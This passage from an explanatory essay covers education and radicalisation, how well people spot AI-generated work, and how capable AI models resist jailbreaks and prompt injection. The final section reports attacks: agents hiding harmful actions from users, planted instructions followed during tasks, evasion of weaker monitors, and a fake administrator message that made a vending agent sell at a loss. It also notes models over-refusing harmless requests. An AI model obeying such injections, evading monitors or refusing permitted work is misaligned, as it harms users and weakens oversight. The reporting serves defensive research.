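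Comparing engineers with doctors and scientists helps test whether intelligence explains the pattern. In many Muslim countries, medicine and science were about as hard to get into as engineering. About 13 percent of the militants with a known degree had studied medicine or science, not far from the share of male students in those subjects in Egypt and Jordan, which was about 10 percent. If high ability made people likely to join, there should have been many more doctors and scientists among the militants.

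### Supporting, joining and being chosen

Education could affect whether people support a violent movement, whether they try to join it, or whether it accepts them. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), the economist Alan Krueger and the historian Jitka Malečková looked at evidence on all three and found little reason to think that more schooling would reduce terrorism.

In a December 2001 poll of 1,357 Palestinians, supporters of armed attacks on Israeli targets outnumbered opponents by 68 percentage points among people with more than a secondary education, 63 points among people with only elementary schooling, and 46 points among people who couldn't read. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had deceived the educated supporters, since they may have followed the conflict more closely or felt its injustices more strongly.

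To study who joins, Krueger and Malečková compared 129 dead fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, with other Lebanese people of similar age. Of the fighters whose schooling was known, 47 percent had attended at least secondary school, against 38 percent of the population. After they adjusted for age and region, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of these men died fighting soldiers, so they may differ from people who attack civilians.

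Palestinian suicide bombers were much more likely than other Palestinians to have finished high school and gone to college, according to research by the economist Claude Berrebi that Krueger and Malečková cite. But organisations decide who carries out these attacks, so the difference may partly reflect whom they choose. A Hamas leader told Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker who interviewed nearly 250 militants and their associates, that far more young men volunteered than the group could use.

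Suppose 1,000 people volunteer, 100 of them graduates, and the planners choose 20. If they think graduates are more reliable and choose 10 of them, half of the bombers will be graduates, although only a tenth of the volunteers were. Berrebi and Efraim Benmelech later reported a reason for planners to prefer graduates. Their 2007 paper found that more educated bombers went to more important targets, killed more people and were less likely to fail.

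Selection by the group is therefore a good explanation for educated suicide bombers, but it explains the engineers in Gambetta and Hertog's research less well. Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that groups generally recruited engineers for their technical skills, and many of the engineers in Hamas were managers. They also argue that friends recruiting friends can't be the whole explanation, because engineers were common in several networks that had developed separately.

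More recently, the World Bank analysed about 3,800 forms, leaked in 2016, that foreigners had filled in when they joined Islamic State in Syria. It found that the recruits were generally better educated than people in their home regions. Some of the difference could reflect who had the money and passport to travel to a war zone, rather than who was willing to join.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a recent American case involving people with technical training, but the courts have yet to settle most of the facts. The group is named after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a blogger whom the authorities describe as its leader. Associated Press reports, such as WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026), describe the members as highly intelligent young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. Several had met through the rationalist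 community in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members try to reason better and often worry about the dangers of AI.

Authorities link the group to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an attack on a California landlord, who was later killed in January 2025. Three days after his death, a border agent, David Maland, and another member, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout in Vermont. The other two dead were Michelle Zajko's parents, who were shot at their home in Pennsylvania.

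Most claims about who was responsible are allegations. Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of opening fire on the border agents, and she has pleaded not guilty to murder. Her lawyers question the accuracy of the police accounts (Keays, 2026, *'Substantial concerns'*). In late September 2026, the judge was still pressing both sides to set a timetable for pretrial motions (*'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*). Prosecutors charged Zajko with her parents' murder in June 2026, and she has denied killing them. LaSota's lawyers deny that she and her friends formed a cult (WTOP News, 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*).

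Even if prosecutors prove every charge, the case will show only that a few clever people can join a violent group. The rationalist community has thousands of members with similar interests and training. Most had nothing to do with the Zizians, and some published warnings about them years before the Vermont shooting.

### Do clever people defend their beliefs better?

Intelligent people may be no easier to recruit than others but harder to talk out of a belief once they hold it, because they can think of more arguments for it. The experiments on myside bias offer some support for this, since more intelligent people listed more arguments and the extra ones were mostly for their own side.

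This doesn't show that educated members stay in cults longer. To test that, researchers would have to follow members with different amounts of education and record when they left. Barker's study shows that leaving was common in the Unification Church, but her overall figures don't separate graduates from other members. Educated members may also find it easier to leave, since a degree helps them get a job outside.

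After the subway attack, Hayashi, the surgeon, confessed to police and testified against other Aum members. Fumihiro Joyu, a graduate who had studied artificial intelligence, instead defended Aum on television. After a prison sentence, he helped lead its successor, Aleph, until he left in 2007 to start his own group.

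## Can experts tell AI-generated work from genuine work?

Aum's scientists had to judge religious claims, for which their training hadn't prepared them, but the Dutch art historian Abraham Bredius was deceived in the field he knew best. In 1937 Bredius, a leading authority on Johannes Vermeer, examined a newly discovered painting of Christ at Emmaus. He called it "every inch a Vermeer", although he thought it quite different from Vermeer's other work. Few colleagues disagreed, because the art world accepted his opinion without question, according to Essential Vermeer's *van meegeren*. In 1945 Han van Meegeren, a minor Dutch artist, confessed that he had painted it.

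Bredius had caught a cruder fake in 1932, when he rejected a supposed Vermeer landscape because it copied parts of a famous one. Van Meegeren's picture didn't borrow from Vermeer in this way, and it suited what scholars already believed. According to Richardson's *The Van Meegeren affair* (1950), they thought Vermeer had painted a series for a secret religious society and had learned from Caravaggio in Italy. Van Meegeren had also mixed his colours with Bakelite, an early plastic. His biographer Jonathan Lopez told Essential Vermeer (2009) that the scientific tests of the time could hardly detect it.

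Bredius needed to know how forgers worked, and knowing even more about Vermeer might not have helped him. *Van Meegeren*, a reader's letter in The Spectator (1951), reports the forger's claim that his imitations would never have fooled him if someone else had painted them. He had reason to exaggerate, but he did know what to look for in a forgery.

Teachers, editors and doctors now face a similar problem. They know what good work in their field looks like, but they may have little experience with AI-generated work.

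### Abstracts, essays and exams

Elliott Casal and Matt Kessler (2023) asked 72 linguists who review for leading journals to judge whether research abstracts came from people or from ChatGPT. The linguists judged four abstracts each and were right only 39 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. None got all four right.

Catherine Gao and colleagues (2023) asked reviewers to tell real medical abstracts from ones ChatGPT had written. The reviewers caught 68 percent of the fakes and mistook 14 percent of the real ones for fakes. They knew some of the abstracts were fake, which probably made them more suspicious than a journal's reviewers would be.

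Teachers have had similar trouble. In a study by Johanna Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024), experienced teachers recognised 38 percent of essays by ChatGPT and 73 percent of essays by school pupils, so they judged most essays of both kinds to be pupils' work. In another study, high-school teachers picked the AI essay out of a pair 70 percent of the time and their students 62 percent of the time, but self-rated knowledge of the subject made no difference in either group. All of these tests used early versions of ChatGPT.

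In the summer of 2023, researchers submitted 63 scripts written entirely by GPT-4 to online psychology exams at the University of Reading, alongside 1,134 from real students (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). The markers, who were academics and trained PhD students, didn't know about the experiment. They flagged four of the 63 AI scripts for misconduct or poor practice, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. They flagged none of the 17 full-length AI essays. The AI scripts also earned grades about half a grade boundary higher than the students' scripts.

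The markers may have had suspicions they didn't report. Their job was to grade the answers, and an accusation of cheating needs better grounds than a feeling that an answer is "too good to be true", which was one of the warning signs in their guidance. Levine's truth-default theory would also predict that people who aren't looking for fakes will miss most of them. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for these exams, because Scarfe and colleagues couldn't tell which real students had used AI.

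### Readers who write with AI

Some people who often use AI for writing do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first asked five people to judge whether each of 60 non-fiction articles was written by a human or AI. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and GPT-4o had written the other half to match their titles and length. Only one person did well, and that person edited AI-generated text every day. The researchers then hired four more people who often used AI for writing, and all four did well on the same articles.

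The five people who often wrote with AI caught 93 percent of the AI articles and mistook 3 percent of the human ones for AI. The four who rarely or never wrote with AI did little better than guessing, catching 57 percent of the AI articles and mistaking 52 percent of the human ones for AI. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

People with little experience of AI models suspected any unusual or fancy word, while frequent users knew which words the models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". Inexperienced readers also thought correct grammar suggested a human writer, but the human articles contained more mistakes. They often took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, though much newspaper writing is neutral.

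Russell and colleagues then gave the five frequent users articles by other models. The table shows the share of AI articles they caught, including some from models instructed to sound human.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to sound human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five readers | 93% | 94% | 79% | 74% |
| Weakest reader | 87% | 80% | 17% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

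Across all five experiments, the majority vote of the five readers misclassified only one of 300 articles. Individual readers were less reliable. One took informal writing as a sign of a human author and missed every article in the last column. Another, who looked mainly for overused words and had never used Claude, mislabeled 30 percent of the human articles in that round as AI-generated.

On average, the five readers were right about 91 percent of the time, but a majority vote among such readers can be nearly perfect. If five readers are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 99 percent of the time.

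A teacher usually marks alone. Suppose a teacher marks 1,000 scripts, 50 of them written by AI, and is as good at spotting AI writing as the five were with GPT-4o. The teacher would catch 46 of the 50 but also accuse 31 honest students, so about two in five accusations would be wrong.

### Art, faces and X-rays

Artists have an advantage in telling AI-generated pictures from human art. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, collected 280 works by human artists in seven styles and had five AI image generators produce 350 matching pictures. Each participant judged 20 images. The table shows how often people recognised AI images and how often they mistook human work for AI. The last column, d', measures how well people tell the two apart.

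| | AI images caught | Human art called AI | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 members of the public | 59% | 41% | 0.47 |
| 3,803 professional artists | 75% | 24% | 1.38 |
| 13 artists experienced in spotting AI images | 85% | 21% | 1.87 |

These figures leave out "not sure" answers. The professional artists were volunteers from social media who spent longer on each image, so some of their advantage may come from caring more about the result. Even so, the gap is large and shows that knowledge of a subject can help. Artists noticed hands, hair and armour that didn't match from one side to the other, which someone who has never drawn them might overlook.

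The same knowledge led the most experienced artists into errors. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, they took the slightly misplaced shadow of a window latch as a sign of AI, but it was a human painter's mistake. They also identified only 65 percent of the images from Adobe Firefly, one of the newer generators, compared with 87 to 96 percent for the other four. They may not yet have learned the typical features of Firefly's images, but the 65 percent figure is based on only a couple of dozen judgements, and the larger group of professional artists identified 75 percent of Firefly's images.

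People in general are poor at spotting deepfakes, which are AI-made media that pass for real. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 percent. The margin of error was 49 to 62 percent, so the average could be no better than guessing. People did best with audio, at 62 percent, and worst with text, at 52 percent.

Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) tested super-recognisers, people with an exceptional memory for faces. Without training, they recognised 41 percent of AI-generated faces as fake, compared with 31 percent for other people. Many of the fakes evidently looked more real than the photographs did. Five minutes of instruction about typical flaws in the fakes, such as odd hair and the wrong number of teeth, raised these shares to 64 and 51 percent, gains larger than the gap between the two groups.

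Mickael Tordjman and colleagues (2026) showed 17 radiologists a set of X-rays, half of them real and half AI-generated. Before the radiologists knew the purpose of the study, only 41 percent of them noticed that some images were artificial. Once they knew, they classified 75 percent of the images correctly. Their years of experience made no clear difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. Long experience may not have helped much because, until recently, almost all the X-rays radiologists saw were real.

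### Does intelligence help?

Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, tested whether people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, are better at recognising AI text. Their 194 American participants, aged 18 to 34, read 96 short news items, half of them written by ChatGPT-3.5, and completed nine visual puzzles.

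On average, participants classified 57 percent of the items correctly. Those who solved more puzzles did better, but empathy made no difference. The estimates imply that someone who solved eight of the nine puzzles would have a d' (a measure of how well a person tells the two kinds of item apart) about 0.36 higher than someone who solved four, which is a substantial difference given that the average d' was only 0.40. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3, about as strong as the link between intelligence and the biases that shrink with ability.

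This is one of the clearer signs that intelligence offers general protection, since the puzzles had nothing to do with writing. But the participants were judging texts of about 50 words from an old model, and even the best tenth were only a little more than 70 percent accurate. Fluid intelligence seems to help people find clues in unfamiliar material, but Russell's inexperienced readers, who didn't know which clues to trust, still missed a lot even with whole articles to work with.

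People who used their phones and social media heavily were no better at telling AI text from human writing. They were more likely to mistake AI text for human writing, although this came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

### Why practice with AI helps

People who wrote with AI became experts at recognising AI text, while heavy phone users gained nothing from seeing so much text online. This is probably because someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows who wrote it, whereas someone scrolling through social media sees a mixture of human and AI writing and rarely finds out which was which.

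*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* points out that earlier studies differ so much in their texts, readers and AI models that it is hard to tell why their results disagree. Jiří Milička and colleagues (2025) therefore gave 255 Czech speakers the same task. Participants saw pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o, and had to tell which was which. Half of them got feedback after each pair, and the others only at the end.

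People who got immediate feedback became more accurate at telling AI text from human text and better at judging when they were likely to be wrong. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt surest. Many had started with false ideas about AI text, expecting it to be stiff or hard to read. Feedback corrected these ideas, which years of teaching or editing human writing would not have done.

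This also explains why experts' results vary so much. Linguists, teachers and radiologists get a lot of practice with genuine work but, until recently, had almost none with AI imitations. Artists could often spot technical flaws in early AI images without that practice, because the image generators made errors of anatomy and perspective that artists train for years to avoid. Early chatbots rarely made grammatical errors, so linguists had fewer flaws to spot.

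Familiarity with AI doesn't always help. In an earlier experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person or an AI system such as GPT-4, then guessed which it was. Neither education nor familiarity with language models predicted who guessed correctly. The researchers had instructed the AI to play a particular character, so it may have avoided the habits that regular users recognize. Knowing about language models is also different from editing their prose every day.

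### Does the advantage last?

AI systems have since become better at passing for people. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), participants talked to a person and an AI system at the same time and had to say which was which. Three systems, when given suitable instructions, fooled them at least half the time. The participants weren't experts in detecting AI, so the experiment can't show how well frequent AI users would have done.

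Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had writers with graduate training in creative writing compare passages of fiction in the styles of well-known authors, some by other trained writers and some by AI. The experts strongly preferred the human passages when the AI worked from ordinary instructions, but they preferred the AI's when the researchers had first trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works. The study measured the experts' preferences, not their ability to detect AI. However, software detectors flagged 97 percent of the AI passages written from ordinary instructions and only 3 percent of those from the specially trained models, so the training seems to have removed the features that make AI prose recognizable.

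The readers in Russell and colleagues' study kept most of their advantage when the models changed, but all the models were from 2024. A person who learned to look for "testament" may do badly against a newer model that no longer overuses the word. Knowledge of fakes therefore goes out of date, unlike knowledge of Vermeer, so experts have to keep practising with each new generation of AI.

AI models have become better at this task. When Russell and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge 30 articles that o1-pro had written to sound human, it caught only two. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports a test on 36,427 documents in which the most capable models were about as accurate as specially trained detectors and made about as few false accusations. The researchers also tested 72 models from the past two years and found that the ability had improved.

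## Are more capable AI models harder to exploit?

Unlike the models that sorted human writing from AI writing, many models face people who want to trick them, because companies now use AI to answer customers, read email and write software. Someone who fools such a model may get it to leak its user's data or spend the user's money, much as a swindler does with a person.

In AI models, the counterpart of intelligence is capability, meaning how well a model performs on tests of knowledge, reasoning and task completion. The counterpart of resisting deception is robustness, meaning how well the model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to make it fail.

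A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a crime. A prompt injection, such as the hidden text that raised AI reviewers' scores, gets a model to follow instructions that an attacker has planted in what it reads.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, but studies differ in what they count as an attempt. Suppose 2 percent of attempts against a model succeed. A study that counts every attempt separately will report 2 percent, while one that counts a task as a success if any of 25 attempts works will report about 40 percent (1 − 0.98^25).

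The answer also depends on the attacker. A more capable model could be harder to fool if attackers' skill stays the same, but no harder if they improve just as quickly. A model that resists most attackers may still be fooled by the most skilled one.

### The gap between attacker and target

The best evidence that capability protects models comes from a red-teaming experiment, in which models attacked each other to test their defenses. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attacking models with 29 targets. They first retrained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they wouldn't refuse to take part. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam.

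More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. The success rate of attacks fell slowly as the target's exam score approached the strongest attacker's, and quickly once the target scored higher. Plotted against the gap between the two scores, the success rate follows an S-curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Panfilov and colleagues describe this curve using log-odds, which for a success rate p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The log-odds is 0 at 50 percent and about 2.2 at 90 percent.

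gap = log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The forecast for human attackers assumes that a person would score 89.8 percent on the exam. The table shows the formula's resulting predictions for increasingly capable targets.

| Target's exam score | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
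| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

If the attacker improves as fast as the target, though, the gap stays at zero and the predicted success rate stays at 31 percent, whether both score 80 or 95. The formula therefore predicts that human attackers will succeed less often as models improve, but not that AI attackers will. It also implies that a model already in use becomes easier to attack whenever someone releases a more capable one.

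All the attackers in this experiment were AI models, so the forecast for human attackers assumes that a person performs like a model with a certain exam score. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people can learn a trick on one task and reuse it on another, which their AI attackers couldn't do. The formula is also least certain for the highest exam scores, where going from 95 to 98 percent takes only a few more correct answers but lowers the predicted success rate from 11 percent to 2 percent.

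Four of the 29 targets, all early Meta models (three sizes of Llama 2 and the smaller of the first Llama 3 models), didn't fit the curve and resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that these models' safety training was unusual. Llama 2 sometimes refused harmless requests too, much as wary readers reject true headlines along with false ones. The Llama 3 model seems to have been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend, so a more capable successor doesn't necessarily keep its predecessor's defences.

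These exceptions also raise doubts about whether the curve reflects capability alone. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more or better safety training, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

The attacks were also limited to imitating a human persuader. The attacking model might invent a role for the target to play, appeal to emotion, or work up to a harmful request over several messages. Other attackers use software to search for odd strings of characters that make a model comply. These searches usually work better, though many need access to the model's internal numbers, called weights.

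*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared how much computation different attacks on small open models need. In one model family, reaching a 50 percent success rate against a model 14 times larger than the smallest took about 20 times as much computation with an automated search, but only 2.8 times as much with ready-made templates. Part of the increase comes simply from running a larger target. After ten steps, the search broke 99 percent of cases on the smallest model and 73 percent on the larger one. Templates broke 99 percent on the smallest and 94 percent on the larger. Size therefore gave little protection against templates, the attack that needed the least computation.

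Making a model more capable can even undo some of its protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights. Template attacks succeeded in 50 percent of cases after training on example answers and in 67 percent after further training on human preferences. They succeeded in 90 percent after a last stage of training on problems with checkable answers, which aims to improve skills such as maths.

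### Time to think

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer. In early 2025 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI gave two of the company's models more computing time to reason, with no extra training against attacks, to test whether this made them harder to exploit. In many of the tests, attackers' success fell towards zero as reasoning time grew. The extra time helped less when the rules were unclear about whether the model should refuse, since a model can then find reasons for either answer.

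This resembles the benefit of analytic thinking in people, who judge headlines better if they check their first impressions. But a model's reasoning gives attackers another way to exploit it. In a competition that collected thousands of successful prompt injections, the most successful strategy was planting text that imitated the model's own reasoning notes. About 4.3 percent of these attempts worked, compared with about 3.2 percent of all attempts.

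### A competition with 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Over three weeks, 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. The models worked as agents that could take actions such as managing email, editing software or clicking through websites. To succeed, an attacker usually had to get the agent both to do something harmful and to hide this in its report to the user.

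Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models, as measured by a test of difficult science questions, tended to be slightly more robust, but the correlation between test score and attack success was only −0.31 and could easily have come from chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same on the test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

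Within the Claude family, more capable models were harder to exploit. Attackers succeeded 1.3 percent of the time against Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 1.0 percent against Sonnet 4.5, and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.5. Models from one developer probably have similar safety training, so this comparison is fairer than one across companies. But it includes only three models, and the developer may have put more work into protecting its most capable one.

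The weak correlation also doesn't rule out that capability protects models. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74, which would mean strong protection, to +0.29, which would mean more capable models are somewhat easier to exploit. All 13 were fairly advanced, and a narrow range of ability makes a correlation look weaker, which may also have happened in the bias experiments on university students. Panfilov and colleagues' targets covered a wider range, from a very small model to OpenAI's o3.

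Even a success rate of 0.5 percent leaves a risk, because an attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 140 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures exaggerate the danger in everyday use, because contestants could see the agent's conversation with its user and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

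### Agents that do whatever they read

Testing a wider range of models doesn't make the link with capability much clearer. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 40 long computing tasks and planted 56 kinds of malicious instructions in the files and other material the models would come across. The table shows how often some of the models followed the planted instructions and how many tasks they could complete without an attack.

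| Model | Followed the planted instructions | Completed tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 92.5% |

GPT-5 followed planted instructions three times as often as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated the instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the real task. It still completed the real task in 94 percent of the attacked runs, so a user who saw only the finished work would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

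GPT-5 may have followed the planted instructions so often partly because it is competent, since a weaker agent may get lost before it reaches the planted text or fail to carry out the instructions there. That explanation doesn't fit Llama 3.2 3B, which could hardly do any of the tasks but followed the planted instructions even more often than GPT-5.

The success rates in the table come from another AI model that read the records of each run and tended to miss some successful attacks. An automatic check for traces such as altered files found success rates of 25.8 percent against GPT-5 and 5.6 percent against GPT-5 Nano, so the gap between them is probably real. The same check rated GPT-5.4 worse, at 19.6 percent. The rates also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding programs, only 22 percent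 worked again.

Across 16 of the models, attack success correlated at −0.28 with MMLU-Pro scores. That calculation leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so it is a poor guide to the most capable models.

A model's capability may be easier to exploit through prompt injection than through a jailbreak. Jailbreaks often contain visibly harmful content, which a more capable model should notice more often. An injected instruction can look like ordinary work, and its source may be the only thing wrong with it. Because developers train models to follow instructions well, a more capable model may also be better at following injected ones.

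### What developers put in

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has spent more than two years trying to break leading companies' safeguards, concludes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into defences. In an earlier public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the differences in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). More capable models tended to be more robust, with a correlation of about 0.31, the same size as in the Arena. The agreement between the two results suggests that capability helps a little.

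The institute's testers took 10 minutes to break one model's defences against requests about biological weapons, using a method that was already public. Against a model released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. By then companies had added layers of protection, such as separate programs that monitor conversations.

But the later model might have been harder to break because it was more capable. Comparing different kinds of request to the same model avoids this problem. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reports that his team needed about five hours to break one model's defences on biological weapons, but about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. The model was equally capable in both tests, so the extra protection must have come mainly from its developer's work on that topic.

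Davies admits that the time taken to break a model is a rough measure, and it depends on the testers' skill. His team has also improved with each round, inventing more elaborate attacks whenever companies strengthened their defences. So far, it has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

### Messages that only a capable model understands

McGuire's model of persuasion predicts that a difficult message will influence able people most, because other people can't understand it. Early attacks on AI models worked this way. In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt reported that encoding a harmful request could get it past GPT-4's safety training. The weaker GPT-3.5 was safe from some of these requests only because it couldn't read them.

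In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that if they filled a very long prompt with hundreds of invented examples of an assistant giving harmful answers, the model would often give harmful answers too. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable because they learn faster from examples in a prompt.

Developers have since largely fixed the encoding problem. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports tests of several Anthropic models. Encodings, ciphers and other fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2 percent of about 47,000 attempts against each of two models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In McGuire's terms, these models still take in the message but have learned not to yield to it.

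Such attacks can still work when a weaker program monitors a stronger model. The UK AI Security Institute warns that an attacker could converse with the stronger model in a language or code that the monitor can't read.

Website designers sometimes use "dark patterns", such as hidden fees or misleading buttons, to steer people into choices they didn't intend. In late 2025 Phil Cuvin, Hao Zhu and Diyi Yang tested AI agents on 700 web tasks with such tricks. The tricks steered the agents to the wrong result in more than 70 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible, the opposite of what Zaremba and colleagues found with jailbreaks. More reasoning may help a model when it has a rule to apply, but not when a page gives it plausible but false directions.

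### Persuading a model

Techniques that swindlers use on people also work on AI models. In 2024 Yi Zeng and colleagues used 40 persuasion techniques from social science research to reword harmful requests. More than 92 percent of the requests succeeded within ten tries on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of Llama 2.

In 2025, Lennart Meincke and colleagues, including the psychologist Robert Cialdini, tested seven classic principles of influence on GPT-4o mini. These included authority, scarcity and the claim that everyone else is doing it, which are common in investment scams. Across 28,000 conversations, the model agreed to objectionable requests 33 percent of the time without these techniques and 72 percent with them. The model learned from human writing, in which people often comply after such appeals, so it could respond this way without feeling any pressure.

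Panfilov and colleagues found that attacker models with higher scores on the social science parts of the exam, such as psychology, tended to be better at breaking other models. Scores on science and engineering questions were less strongly linked to attack success. The researchers suggest that good attackers draw on knowledge of how people think, but the difference is weak evidence for this because all the exam scores tended to rise together.

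Newer models haven't consistently resisted persuasion better than older ones. Franco tested three models with 7,826 harmful requests each. One method reworded the request persuasively in a single attempt, and the other had an attacking model rewrite it repeatedly based on the target's replies. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies rated the answer harmful.

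| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single persuasive attempt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Repeated rewriting | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Single persuasive attempt, replies only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Repeated rewriting, replies only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

A single persuasive attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 about 18 times as often as against its predecessor, Fable 5. Franco switched to a better attacking model between the two tests, which could account for some of the difference. He argues that a stronger attacker should have helped about as much with repeated rewriting, where the gap was much smaller. But the new attacker may have been better at persuasive writing in particular. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but its exact size uncertain.

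Fable 5.1 also improved in one respect, as repeated rewriting on child safety topics worked about half as often as it had on Fable 5. A new version can improve on one kind of request and get worse on another, so its overall capability is a poor guide to how well it resists either.

The replies-only rows separate good judgement from general caution, as signal detection theory does for people. Fable 5 did best against repeated rewriting largely because it left nearly half of the attempts unanswered. When it answered, it was almost as easy to break as Opus 4.8. Against single persuasive attempts, Fable 5 still did far better when it answered, so caution alone doesn't explain that advantage.

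Caution has drawbacks for agents too. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, followed planted instructions only 8.4 percent of the time, but its task completion fell from 75 percent without an attack to 53 percent under attack.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Domain expertise protected people better than general intelligence did, and the nearest equivalent for a model is training against attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI trains its models this way. They trained an AI attacker, GPT-Red, alongside the models it attacked. GPT-Red earned a reward when a prompt injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they ignored the injection and finished the task. As the defenders learned to resist simple tricks, GPT-Red had to find subtler ones, which gave the defenders harder practice.

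Training against attackers affected the defender's robustness even when its starting ability was fixed. In a controlled experiment with a smaller model, Wallace and colleagues compared attackers that didn't learn with one that did. Training against the one that learned made the defender most robust, and the improvement carried over to attacks it hadn't trained on.

Special training also mattered for the attacker. GPT-Red started from the same weights as the general model GPT-5.5, and the two did about equally well on easier attacks against a coding agent. On harder ones, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks that worked. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that a model trained specifically to attack might do much better than expected from its exam score, and GPT-Red seems to be an example. It also succeeded in more of the Arena's scenarios than the human contestants had, although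 Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of kinds of attack that it doesn't.

GPT-Red attacked several generations of OpenAI's models in a test based on the Arena. Its success rate fell with each generation, to less than 4 percent against GPT-5.6, the model trained on its attacks. The models also became more capable over the same period, so the fall alone doesn't show how much the training contributed. All but one of the human contestants' old attacks failed against GPT-5.6, and the researchers attribute the exception to a marking error. But the organisers had given OpenAI the attacks on its own models, so its researchers may already have known some of them.

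GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest material. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on types of task it hadn't practised. It resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the attacks, depending on the test, though some of the recorded failures were marking errors. These figures come from OpenAI, which has reason to present its own product's defences well.

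Training models against attacks seems to help much more than phishing training helps office workers. Many employees skipped their training, whereas a model goes through all of its training and can be trained on far more attacks than a person would meet in a lifetime.

### Where models differ from people

A person who catches a swindler lying will be warier of him next time. A model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so an attacker can fail hundreds of times without making it suspicious. In the Arena, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The models didn't become harder to fool as the contest went on, and contestants kept finding attacks that worked.

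Attackers can also rehearse against AI agents in ways that swindlers can't rehearse against people. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise in a simulation of a real vending machine business that an AI agent ran in the company's office. GPT-Red then sent the real agent a message that appeared to come from an administrator, and got it to cut prices, order new stock to sell at a loss and cancel another customer's order.

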